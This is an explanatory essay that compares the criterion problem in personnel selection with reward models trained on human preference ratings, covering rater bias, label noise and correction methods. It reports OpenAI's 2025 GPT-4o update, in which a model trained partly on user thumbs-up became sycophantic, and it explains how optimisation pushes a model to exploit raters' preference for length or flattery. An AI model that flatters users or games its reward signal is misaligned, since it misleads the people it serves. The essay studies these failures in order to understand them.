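# The criterion problem when reward models learn from human ratings

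## What a criterion is and how human ratings became one for AI

The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a sound measure of success for judging a test or any other predictor. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers hire and appraise workers, have struggled with it since the early twentieth century. Developers of AI chatbots now face it too when they use human ratings of a chatbot's responses to build a reward model, a program that scores further responses during training. Flaws in the ratings can pass into the scores and then into the chatbot.

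The criterion problem is easiest to see in hiring. Suppose a manager at a call centre wants to know whether a hiring test works. She gives it to two hundred new employees, asks their supervisors to rate them a year later, and computes the correlation between test scores and ratings, which psychologists call a validity coefficient. A high coefficient seems to show that the test picks out good workers.

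Suppose, though, that supervisors rate people partly on how likeable they are. For simplicity, let each rating be the sum of real performance and likeability, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The manager is choosing between two tests. A problem-solving exercise correlates 0.4 with real performance and not at all with likeability. A short interview correlates only 0.2 with performance but 0.5 with likeability. Each test's correlation with the ratings is then the sum of its two correlations divided by the square root of two, which is 0.28 for the exercise and 0.49 for the interview. The manager adopts the interview, even though it correlates half as strongly with real performance, and so hires largely for likeability. She can't find the mistake in her data, because the ratings are her only record of performance.

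Likeability does much less damage if none of the candidate tests measures it, because it then lowers all their validity coefficients in the same proportion and the best test still ranks first. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, credits Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, with the rule that a bias in the ratings distorts the choice of tests only where it correlates with the tests. Gottfredson adds that an employer seldom knows whether they correlate.

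The supervisors' ratings in this story are the *criterion*, the measure of success against which someone builds or judges a predictor. The manager would rather have the *ultimate criterion*, which is everything that success in the job consists of. The psychologist Robert Thorndike described it in 1949 as "very complex and never completely accessible". Brown quotes this line in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* and draws the two criteria as overlapping circles, using an administrative assistant as the example. Typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients fall in the overlap because they matter and the employer measures them. Filing, creativity and communication skills also matter, but the employer doesn't measure them. Liking and attractiveness affect the measure but aren't part of the job.

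The overlap is called *relevance*, which Brown defines as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. *Criterion deficiency* is the part of real success that the measure leaves out, and *criterion contamination* is variation in the measure that comes from things irrelevant to success. Nobody can calculate relevance, because that would require measurements of the ultimate criterion. Gottfredson therefore speaks of a "hypothetical" validity, which in practice rests on judgement and on theories about how job performance helps an organisation.

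Textbooks differ slightly on what counts as contamination. Brown includes random measurement error as well as systematic bias. It is better to keep the two apart, because the effect of a supervisor's bad mood on the day of the appraisal tends to cancel out once enough supervisors have rated enough people, but no amount of averaging removes a fondness for charming employees that most supervisors share.

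### Four kinds of criterion bias

Deficiency and contamination are two of the four biases in Brogden and Taylor's classification. The other two, unequal scale units and wrong weighting, arise when someone turns judgements into numbers and adds them up. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, still uses the list. All four biases occur in the labels that developers use to train AI.

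A criterion is deficient when it omits part of what it should measure. A factory that judges workers by counting finished units misses whether they help colleagues or prevent problems. Similarly, a thumbs-up given right after reading a chatbot's reply can't reflect how the advice turned out. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT fawn on its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with a chatbot change over time.

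A criterion is contaminated when something extraneous affects it. SIOP lists liking for a subordinate, expectations about the person's qualifications, and shared ethnicity with the supervisor among the influences on supervisors' ratings. For ratings of AI responses, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the rater disproportionately.

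Unequal scale units arise when equal steps on a scale represent unequal differences in quality. On a form that runs from "poor" through "satisfactory" and "exceeds expectations" to "outstanding", the first step may separate an employee who loses customers from one who keeps them, while the last separates two people whose work barely differs. The form records both differences as one point. Labels for AI can lose the size of a difference entirely. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters used an eight-point scale to record their preference between two responses. Lambert explains that the developers then reduced each rating to a binary signal, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one had the same effect on the reward model's training.

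A measure can contain all the right elements and still be flawed because it weights them wrongly. For example, a sales office might give volume and customer complaints equal weight in its bonus formula, although complaints cost it far more. When raters give an AI response one overall score, they don't report how they weighted its qualities, so researchers have to estimate the weights afterwards. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used regression to estimate how much each of ten separately recorded error types lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered it, but had much less weight. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, at under 1% of outputs. The experiment therefore can't show that raters would overlook these errors if they were common.

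### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that brings human ratings into AI training. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and that developers have usually trained further on sample answers. Human ratings then enter in three stages, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard pipeline.

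First, people compare responses. Raters (called annotators or labellers in machine learning) see a prompt with two responses and record which is better, producing a preference label. Many of these raters work for data companies and follow long instructions that the company and the AI developer have agreed on. Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves, and because many requests have no correct answer. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course as the textbook, gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish.

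There is also no expert answer key to check the labels against. The early paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons in the best-covered part of the data. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their agreement reached about 95% only when they discussed the comparisons.

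Next, developers fit the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward *r*. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these numbers to the raters' choices. For two responses *a* and *b*,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the reward model gives *a* a score of 2 and *b* a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers *a* at about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each label in favour of *a* raises the score of *a* relative to *b*, and each label in favour of *b* does the reverse.

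The formula can also be run in reverse, to convert a preference rate into a gap in reward. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a reply after its spelling mistake is corrected, and 60% prefer one after a wrong drug dose is corrected. The formula gives a gap of 2.9 points for the spelling correction and 0.4 for the dose correction. The gap reflects how reliably raters choose one response over another, not how much better that response is. This is the problem of unequal scale units again, and here the formula itself produces it. Contamination can be measured in the same points. If raters pick the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will score the longer one a full point higher.

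In the last stage, developers train the chatbot, called the *policy* in this role. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts without a person having to look at each new response.

Commercial systems are more complicated than this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says that their relative weight shapes the model's behaviour. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is an error of weighting across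 the whole training run, separate from any contamination in the clicks themselves.

Besides human raters, developers now use AI models to produce labels, and they can build preference pairs automatically where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI labels used for the newest models is not public.

### What carries over from hiring, and what does not

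The call-centre manager and the AI developer are doing recognisably similar things:

| In personnel selection | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Worker | Response |
| Supervisor | Rater |
| Performance rating | Preference label |
| Selection test | Reward model |
| Hiring on test scores | Training the policy on reward scores |
| Everything that makes a good worker | Everything that makes a good response |

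The comparison is useful because researchers have spent a century studying what goes wrong with the ratings in the left-hand column. But it fails in two places, and both make the problem worse for AI.

The first difference is where the predictor comes from. Psychologists usually write a selection test based on what they think the job requires, and only then check it against supervisors' ratings. Employers may use the ratings to weight the parts of the test, but not to write the questions. Developers instead fit a reward model to the criterion itself, adjusting it repeatedly until it reproduces the labels. The model will pick up any feature of a response that helps it do this, whether or not the feature has anything to do with quality.

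This makes Brogden and Taylor's rule much less reassuring. A typing test cannot measure charm, so a supervisor's bias toward charming typists does not change how typing tests rank against each other. A reward model's input, however, is the same text the rater reads. If length, flattery or a confident opening consistently sways raters, the model can detect that feature in the text, so the bias becomes correlated with the predictor more or less by construction. The exceptions are influences that leave no trace in the response, such as a rater's tiredness, or the side of the screen on which a response appeared if the developer shuffled the sides.

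Fitting a reward model to human ratings also weakens the usual test of it. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model scores the rater's preferred response higher. If the same kind of raters labeled those comparisons under the same instructions, a model that has learned their biases will be counted as accurate when it reproduces them. Lambert calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a good policy, and a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce one.

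The second difference is that the policy changes in response to the score. A hiring test leaves the applicants mostly unchanged, so a contaminated criterion can at worst make the manager pick the wrong people from the pool she has. An AI developer could work the same way by having a finished model write sixteen responses and keeping the one with the highest score. But training changes the model itself, so it produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of response that were rare or absent when the raters did their work.

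The closest workplace parallel is what happens to ratings once pay depends on them. Gottfredson lists "susceptibility to compromise" among the properties of any performance measure. Supervisors and employees may not care much about ratings that a psychologist collects for research. When the same ratings decide promotions, both have a stake in the outcome and may start gaming them, and the validity found in the original research may no longer hold. She cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett that scores on the same measure, taken once for research and once for appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated. Employers can reduce this risk with care, but AI training works by pushing the model toward higher scores at every step.

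The 2025 ChatGPT episode involved both differences. Training for the update rewarded responses that users had approved with a click. Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small group of users, judging it partly by the same kind of clicks, and those users seemed to like it. A few of the company's own testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

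### Why the problem has lasted

Personnel research developed in the early 1900s as employers faced urgent problems, such as high accident rates and large numbers of workers quitting. According to Gottfredson, the criteria "leapt out" at these employers, who had no way to predict them. Psychologists supplied hundreds of tests. In 1946 John Jenkins, a psychologist who had led the US Navy's wartime research on pilot selection, observed that the literature of the previous two decades held hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on the criteria they were supposed to predict. Four years later Brogden and Taylor treated "the criterion problem" as a familiar term whose importance psychologists widely recognised, but noted that there had been little systematic work on constructing criteria.

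Much work followed without settling the matter. In 1957 Robert Wherry summed up the state of the field: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". Gottfredson found the remark still apt in 1991. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed the subject from 1917 onward and found that most if not all of the pioneers of industrial psychology had addressed it at some point. Kell (2022), in *The criterion problem in cross-cultural performance research*, still introduced it as a serious challenge.

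Part of the explanation is that supervisors' ratings are cheap, exist for nearly every job, and seem plausible to clients, since a supervisor ought to know who works well. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) adds that most people assume test scores are meaningful in themselves, so they never ask what the test was validated against. The deeper reason is that a psychologist can check a test against a criterion, but she would need a better criterion to check the first one, and if she had it, she would already be using it.

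AI research has quickly repeated some of this history. Ghafouri and colleagues make a complaint about RLHF similar to Jenkins's. They say researchers have put enormous effort into better reward models and training algorithms, and much less into asking whether the labels measure what everyone assumes they measure. They find three assumptions in the pipeline: that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the labelling task captures that preference, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. One could add a fourth, that what raters prefer is what makes a response good.

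Critics of the ratings hold four main views about which of these assumptions does the most harm. The first is that flawed ratings are mostly noise from raters who slip or guess, which will average out with enough labels. The second is that raters tend to err in the same direction, for instance towards long or flattering answers, so averaging leaves the error in place. The third is that averaging is itself the problem, because raters who disagree may want different things from an AI, and their disagreement is information worth keeping. The fourth is that the worst fault lies in what raters never get to judge, such as whether a fluent claim is true or what happens when someone follows the advice, which even unanimous ratings would not reveal.

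## The view that flawed ratings are mostly noise

On the first view, most errors in human ratings are accidents, such as a rater misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, and they average out over enough labels. Personnel psychologists developed the best argument for this view long before reward models existed.

### Why an unreliable criterion can pick the right test

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from measurement error. For ratings, psychologists usually estimate it by asking two supervisors to rate the same employees and correlating the two sets of ratings.

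The call-centre manager's ratings were half performance and half likeability. Suppose the likeability half were random noise instead, so that the ratings had a reliability of 0.5. The problem-solving exercise, which correlates 0.4 with real performance, would correlate 0.28 with these ratings. The interview, which correlates 0.2 with performance, would correlate 0.14. Both correlations would shrink by the same proportion, so the manager would now choose the right test.

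She can also recover the original figures. The *correction for attenuation* divides an observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the criterion)

The square root of 0.5 is 0.71, and dividing by it turns 0.28 back into 0.4 and 0.14 back into 0.2.

According to Gottfredson's general rule, an unreliable criterion selects the same set of tests as a reliable one if the sample is large enough and both measure the same kind of performance. The weights on the tests are proportionately lower, but the resulting formula still picks the same applicants. She makes an exception for employers who use ratings directly to decide on pay or promotion, since every error then rewards the wrong person. This exception mostly doesn't apply to RLHF, because the reward model learns from many thousands of labels at once and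 a single mistaken label doesn't decide what the chatbot will say.

### Randomly flipped labels

The same reasoning works for preference labels. Suppose a fraction *P* of raters really prefer response *a* to response *b*, and an accident reverses each label with probability *e*. A label can end up favouring *a* in two ways: the rater preferred *a* and no accident happened, or she preferred *b* and one did. Adding the two chances gives

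(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

If 90% of raters prefer *a* and accidents reverse 20% of labels, 74% of the labels favour *a*. For any error rate *e* below one half, the majority still favours the better response, so enough labels will still identify it. But the errors shrink the estimated gap between the two responses' scores. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a 90% preference into a gap of 2.2 points and a 74% preference into a gap of only 1.05.

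The shrinkage is less uniform than in hiring, because large gaps lose a greater share of their size than small ones. A 60% preference becomes 56%, which shrinks its gap by about 40%, while the gap for the 90% preference shrinks by just over half. Even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so no gap can exceed 1.4 points. Somebody who knows *e* can undo this shrinkage too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits each label. The corrected version takes (1 − *e*) times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts *e* times the loss for the opposite label, and divides the result by (1 − 2*e*). Over many labels, the effect of the flips cancels out. The guide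 suggests that values of *e* between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real datasets.

Random flips still increase the number of labels a developer needs. Flipping a fraction *e* of labels at random multiplies a majority's lead over 50% by (1 − 2*e*), and multiplies the number of labels needed to measure a small lead by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)². At a flip rate of 20%, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels as she would without errors. At 40%, she needs 25 times as many.

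The most general result in the view's favour comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they study how much true reward a policy can gain from *M* comparisons if training may move it only a distance *K* from its starting point. The gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. They prove this for error-free labels and for labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, under which raters err mostly on close calls. Such noise changes only a constant in the guaranteed gain. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs, from which much smaller models learned. The law still fitted when about a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones, although the policy needed more comparisons to gain as much. The proof requires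 each label's error to be independent of the others.

Accuracy declines slowly in other experiments too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fell from 84% with the original labels to 80% with a quarter of them randomised and 76% with half randomised. A random label is right about half the time by chance, so randomising half of the labels is roughly like flipping a quarter of them. Accuracy fell most on reasoning questions and difficult chat questions.

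### How reliable single raters are

For many years the standard estimate of the reliability of one supervisor's ratings was 0.52, from a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996). Recent estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that older studies often compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior manager who didn't directly supervise the employee. In 22 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly, they found an average reliability of 0.65. The average was 0.67 for ratings that researchers collected and 0.60 for those that employers actually used.

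Zhou and colleagues also found an average interrater reliability of 0.65, across 132 samples, in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024). Their method keeps very large studies from dominating the average, whereas most of the people behind the 1996 figure came from one study. They found 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, and advise against using a single average for all jobs.

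Adding raters helps quickly if their errors are independent. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters, each with reliability *R*:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Three supervisors at 0.65 give 1.95 / 2.30, or about 0.85. At the older figure of 0.52, three supervisors give 0.76.

Papers on preference datasets usually report percentages of agreement instead. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of the pairs, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and raters for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before 68% of the time.

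Converting these percentages to correlations puts them on roughly the same scale as the supervisors' figures. If the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, the correlation between two sets of choices is twice the agreement rate minus one. The last column below assumes that every disagreement comes from independent mistakes by equally careful raters.

| Comparison | Agreement | Reliability of one label | Implied flip rate |
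|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and raters, HH-RLHF | 63% | 0.26 | 25% |
| Same raters after three days | 68% | 0.36 | 20% |
| Researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 73% | 0.46 | 16% |
| Raters in *TaP* | 80% | 0.60 | 11% |

A single label is therefore usually less reliable than a single supervisor. If one label has a reliability of 0.36, developers would need ten raters per pair to reach the 0.85 that three supervisors achieve. They typically collect only one label per pair. The public dataset MultiPref has four, and *ResponseRank* (2025) used one of them at random to imitate ordinary RLHF data. Collecting one label per pair can be reasonable, because a reward model averages over similar pairs as well as over repeated judgements of the same pair. On the noise view, ten thousand pairs with one label each may well train a better model than a thousand pairs with ten.

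Agreement also depends on which pairs a team keeps. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the team had removed 15% of the samples because the raters couldn't reach a consensus. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the samples, far above the 6% that guessing would produce, and exactly two agreed on another 53%.

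One detail of the three-day study supports the noise view. Raters who had called a response "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". If errors are concentrated in close calls, most of them involve responses of nearly equal quality and so do little harm. But ten raters are too few to settle this, and they also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

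### The dispute over correcting for low reliability

The less reliable a psychologist believes her criterion to be, the better her test looks after the correction for attenuation. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.37 if the criterion's reliability is 0.65, 0.42 if it is 0.52, and 0.60 if it is 0.25.

LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, argued that much of the apparent improvement in selection tests came from correcting for unreliable performance ratings. Older research had suggested that a single test explains at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, while newer studies put the figure as high as 36%. They thought researchers had stopped asking how low a reliability is too low. When they applied the usual corrections to several tests at once, the share of the variance in performance that the tests jointly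 explained looked suspect.

The correction divides the share of rating variance that the tests explain by the reliability of the ratings. At a reliability of 0.52, any set of tests that explained more than 52% of the variance in ratings would therefore explain more than 100% of the variance in real performance. Oh and Le use similar arithmetic in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (2024) to argue against a proposal to treat only a quarter of rating variance as genuine. Under that proposal, a test that correlated 0.60 with ratings would account for 144% of the genuine variance.

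In 2014, Shen, Cucina, Walmsley and Seltzer replied to LeBreton and colleagues in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52*. Other defenders of the correction noted that meta-analyses of separate samples had also arrived at 0.52. A low estimate can still be correct, and if combining several tests gives an impossible result, other errors in the inputs may be the cause. The newer evidence somewhat favors the critics on the size of the estimate. Correcting with a reliability of 0.65 raises an observed correlation by 24%, compared with 39% for a reliability of 0.52. But the newer evidence doesn't show that the correction is mistaken in principle.

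Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommend correcting for unreliability in nearly every study, but leaning toward the higher of two plausible reliabilities because it gives the smaller correction. The choice of reliability can change how selection methods rank as well as their estimated validity. Assessment centres, which put candidates through simulated work tasks, mostly serve to select managers. When Sackett and colleagues replaced a general reliability of 0.60 with a figure of 0.46 for managers, the estimated validity of assessment centres rose from 0.29 to 0.33, which moved them from eighth place among selection methods to a tie for fourth. An unreliable criterion does not change the ranking of tests only if the same criterion applies to all of them.

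AI developers face the same temptation to assume more noise, since it makes their models look more accurate. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of held-out labels. If random flips affect 20% of those labels, a perfect model would match only 80%, and this one is right about 83% of the time. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 25%, the same model appears to be right 90% of the time. Her estimate rises because she assumed more rater error, without any new evidence about the model.

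### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two quite different models on the altered data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Each condition had five training runs for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

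Accuracy on the test pairs fell only slightly at first. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The reward margin, the average gap in score between the preferred and the rejected response, shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma.

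Defenders of the noise view can cite this result because the reward model ranked responses almost as well with nearly a third of its labels wrong, and critics can cite it because the signal halved while accuracy, the usual test, barely changed. The flipping formula predicts both results, since random flips preserve the order of responses, which accuracy measures, but shrink the gaps between them, which the margin measures. By the formula, swapping 19% of labels halves the gap for a pair on which 90% of raters agree, and swapping 25% halves it for a pair on which they are almost evenly split. DeBERTa came fairly close to this prediction, and Gemma's margin shrank less than predicted. A smaller margin alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has gone wrong.

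Some of Wu's other measurements are harder to reconcile with the noise view. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 20% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong while 8% went from wrong to right. The random errors also made the model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. The ordinary correlation dropped to 0.15 because the scores bunched together, while the rank correlation reached 0.39.

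This affected which responses the model would choose. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored these picks with a model trained on the original labels. The clean model's picks scored 0.335 points higher than random picks, but this gain shrank to about zero when 50% of the labels were swapped. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and developers normally have neither.

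These swaps came on top of whatever errors HH-RLHF already contained. Wu puts those at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement rate. If all the disagreement came from independent slips, the error rate would be about 25%, which would make the models' tolerance more impressive. Both models are far smaller than the reward models in commercial use, and larger ones may tolerate more errors.

The same paper includes an experiment in which fifty participants compared pairs of responses and then explained some of their choices. In four of the twenty trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering. But the switch happened after the choice, and the page didn't show the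 other response for comparison, so the 91% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary label is wrong. The participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels, which was only 56%, is more relevant.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations that support treating flawed ratings as noise all depend on errors being independent of each other, equally likely in both directions, and unrelated to what the responses contain.

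Independence between errors matters most for the reliability figures. Suppose the call-centre ratings are again half likeability, and two supervisors like the same people to the same degree. Their ratings agree perfectly, so the reliability is 1.0, the correction for attenuation changes nothing, and the manager still picks the interview. High agreement shows that raters respond to the same thing, which may or may not be quality. Errors can also be linked within one rater's work, as when someone misunderstands an instruction and repeats the mistake across a thousand pairs.

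Errors that favour one side can reverse the majority preference, not just narrow it. Say 60% of raters would prefer a short, correct answer to a long, padded one if they read both carefully. If 30% of all labels are flipped at random, the short answer still gets 54% of them. Now suppose that 30% of the raters who favour the short answer choose the long one by mistake, but no one makes the opposite mistake, because people who skim tend to take length as a sign of effort. The short answer then gets 42% of the labels. The reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels make it more certain of that order.

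Corrections for random noise can backfire when errors depend on the content. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips of preference labels with flips that depended on length and taught the model that shorter is better. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a training method that explicitly allows for noise, did worse than ordinary DPO, which does not.

Wu also reversed 30% of labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins changed 23% of DeBERTa's rankings, while reversing those with the smallest margins changed 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. This suggests that errors on close calls can be harmful. But because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, the result applies only if raters are consistently wrong about subtle differences, for example because they can't spot a small factual error in the more polished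 answer. Raters who merely guess on close calls would get about half of them right, and Aouad and colleagues' result covers these milder errors.

A developer can sometimes model errors that depend on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a method that estimates each label's chance of being wrong from features of the pair, such as length. In tests with artificial flips, it outperformed methods that assume one flip rate for all labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to doubtful labels. In simulations, it did slightly better than a standard model of random flips, but its error more than doubled as the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%. Methods that assumed some flipping did worse than necessary when there was none. In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they could check which labels were wrong.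 A developer working with real raters has to guess which features mislead them, and disagreement between raters will not reveal a bias they share.

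## The view that ratings are contaminated in systematic ways

On the second view, ratings are wrong in consistent directions, so more labels from the same people won't correct them. Personnel psychologists call a systematic pattern caused by the rater a *rater effect*. They have catalogued these effects for more than a century, and some matter much less for preference labels than for supervisors' ratings.

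### The classic rater effects

*Halo* is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence every specific judgement about them. Edward Thorndike, Robert's father, published the landmark research on it in 1920. The early handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.64 with his ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence may well help a cadet to lead, but it seems unlikely to be so closely related to physique.

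Some of the correlation between ratings of different qualities is real, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating errors and found four different ways of measuring halo. All four rely on patterns in the ratings, such as high correlations between dimensions, that a consistently good worker would also produce. Saal and colleagues also repeat Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's warning that only an experiment can establish the strong claim about halo, which is that a general impression changes judgements even when the rater has enough information to judge each quality separately.

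*Severity* is the tendency to rate everyone lower than they deserve, and *leniency* is the opposite. Researchers often measured both by comparing a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale. Saal and colleagues point out that this assumes the employees are average, when employers try hard to hire people who are better than that. A better method compares several raters of the same people. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, cites a 1995 analysis of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses in which severity and leniency accounted for over a quarter of the variance in ratings. A later study of doctors gave nearly the same result. Severity also depends on the purpose of the ratings. Across 22 studies, ratings for pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development.

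Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, which psychologists call *central tendency*. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from the broader problem of *range restriction*, in which ratings bunch together anywhere on the scale. A supervisor who gives everyone a 6 or a 7 out of 7 isn't avoiding extremes, but an employer learns as little from her ratings as from those of a supervisor who gives everyone a 4.

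Liking is the contaminant in the call-centre example, and it appears to be a large one in practice. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, examined supervisors' ratings of employees after one month and after five. Liking had a very large association with the ratings, independent of the employee's ability. Other biases seem to have changed with longer acquaintance. Supervisors' expectations about an employee's qualifications were related to the ratings at one month but not at five. Shared ethnicity had no association with the ratings at one month, but by five months supervisors rated subordinates of their own ethnic group significantly higher.

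When Lefkowitz and Battista statistically controlled for these influences, the estimated validity of the hiring tests fell substantially. This suggests that contamination had inflated the tests' apparent validity, as it did for the interview that the call-centre manager adopted. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, since supervisors may like people partly because they work well. If so, controlling for liking removes some real differences in performance along with the bias.

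### Adjusting scores for the rater

Severity is the easiest of these effects to correct, because a researcher can estimate how harsh each rater is from work that several of them have judged. The usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply to AI outputs, it reads:

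log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a score of *k* rather than the score just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the quality of output *n*, which is what the researcher wants to know
- δ_i, the difficulty of item *i*, meaning the aspect under judgement, such as coherence or accuracy. It is high if outputs rarely score well on that aspect.
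- ρ_j, the severity of rater *j*
- τ_jk, the threshold that rater *j* applies between scores *k* − 1 and *k*

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is zero. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0), the right side equals 1. If she gives a 5 or a 6, the chance that it is a 6 is 73%, by the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the right side is zero and the chance is 50%. The model estimates the raters' severities from their scores and then removes them from the estimates of quality.

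The thresholds capture central tendency. A rater who avoids extremes gives a 7 only to an excellent summary and a 1 only to a terrible one, so her thresholds lie far apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret widely spread thresholds in their results as a sign of central tendency, although one passage of their paper describes the opposite pattern.

They applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's early summarisation project, which produced *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen trained raters had scored 639 summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. (The paper also gives 639 as the number of articles.) The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another took the first three sentences of each article.

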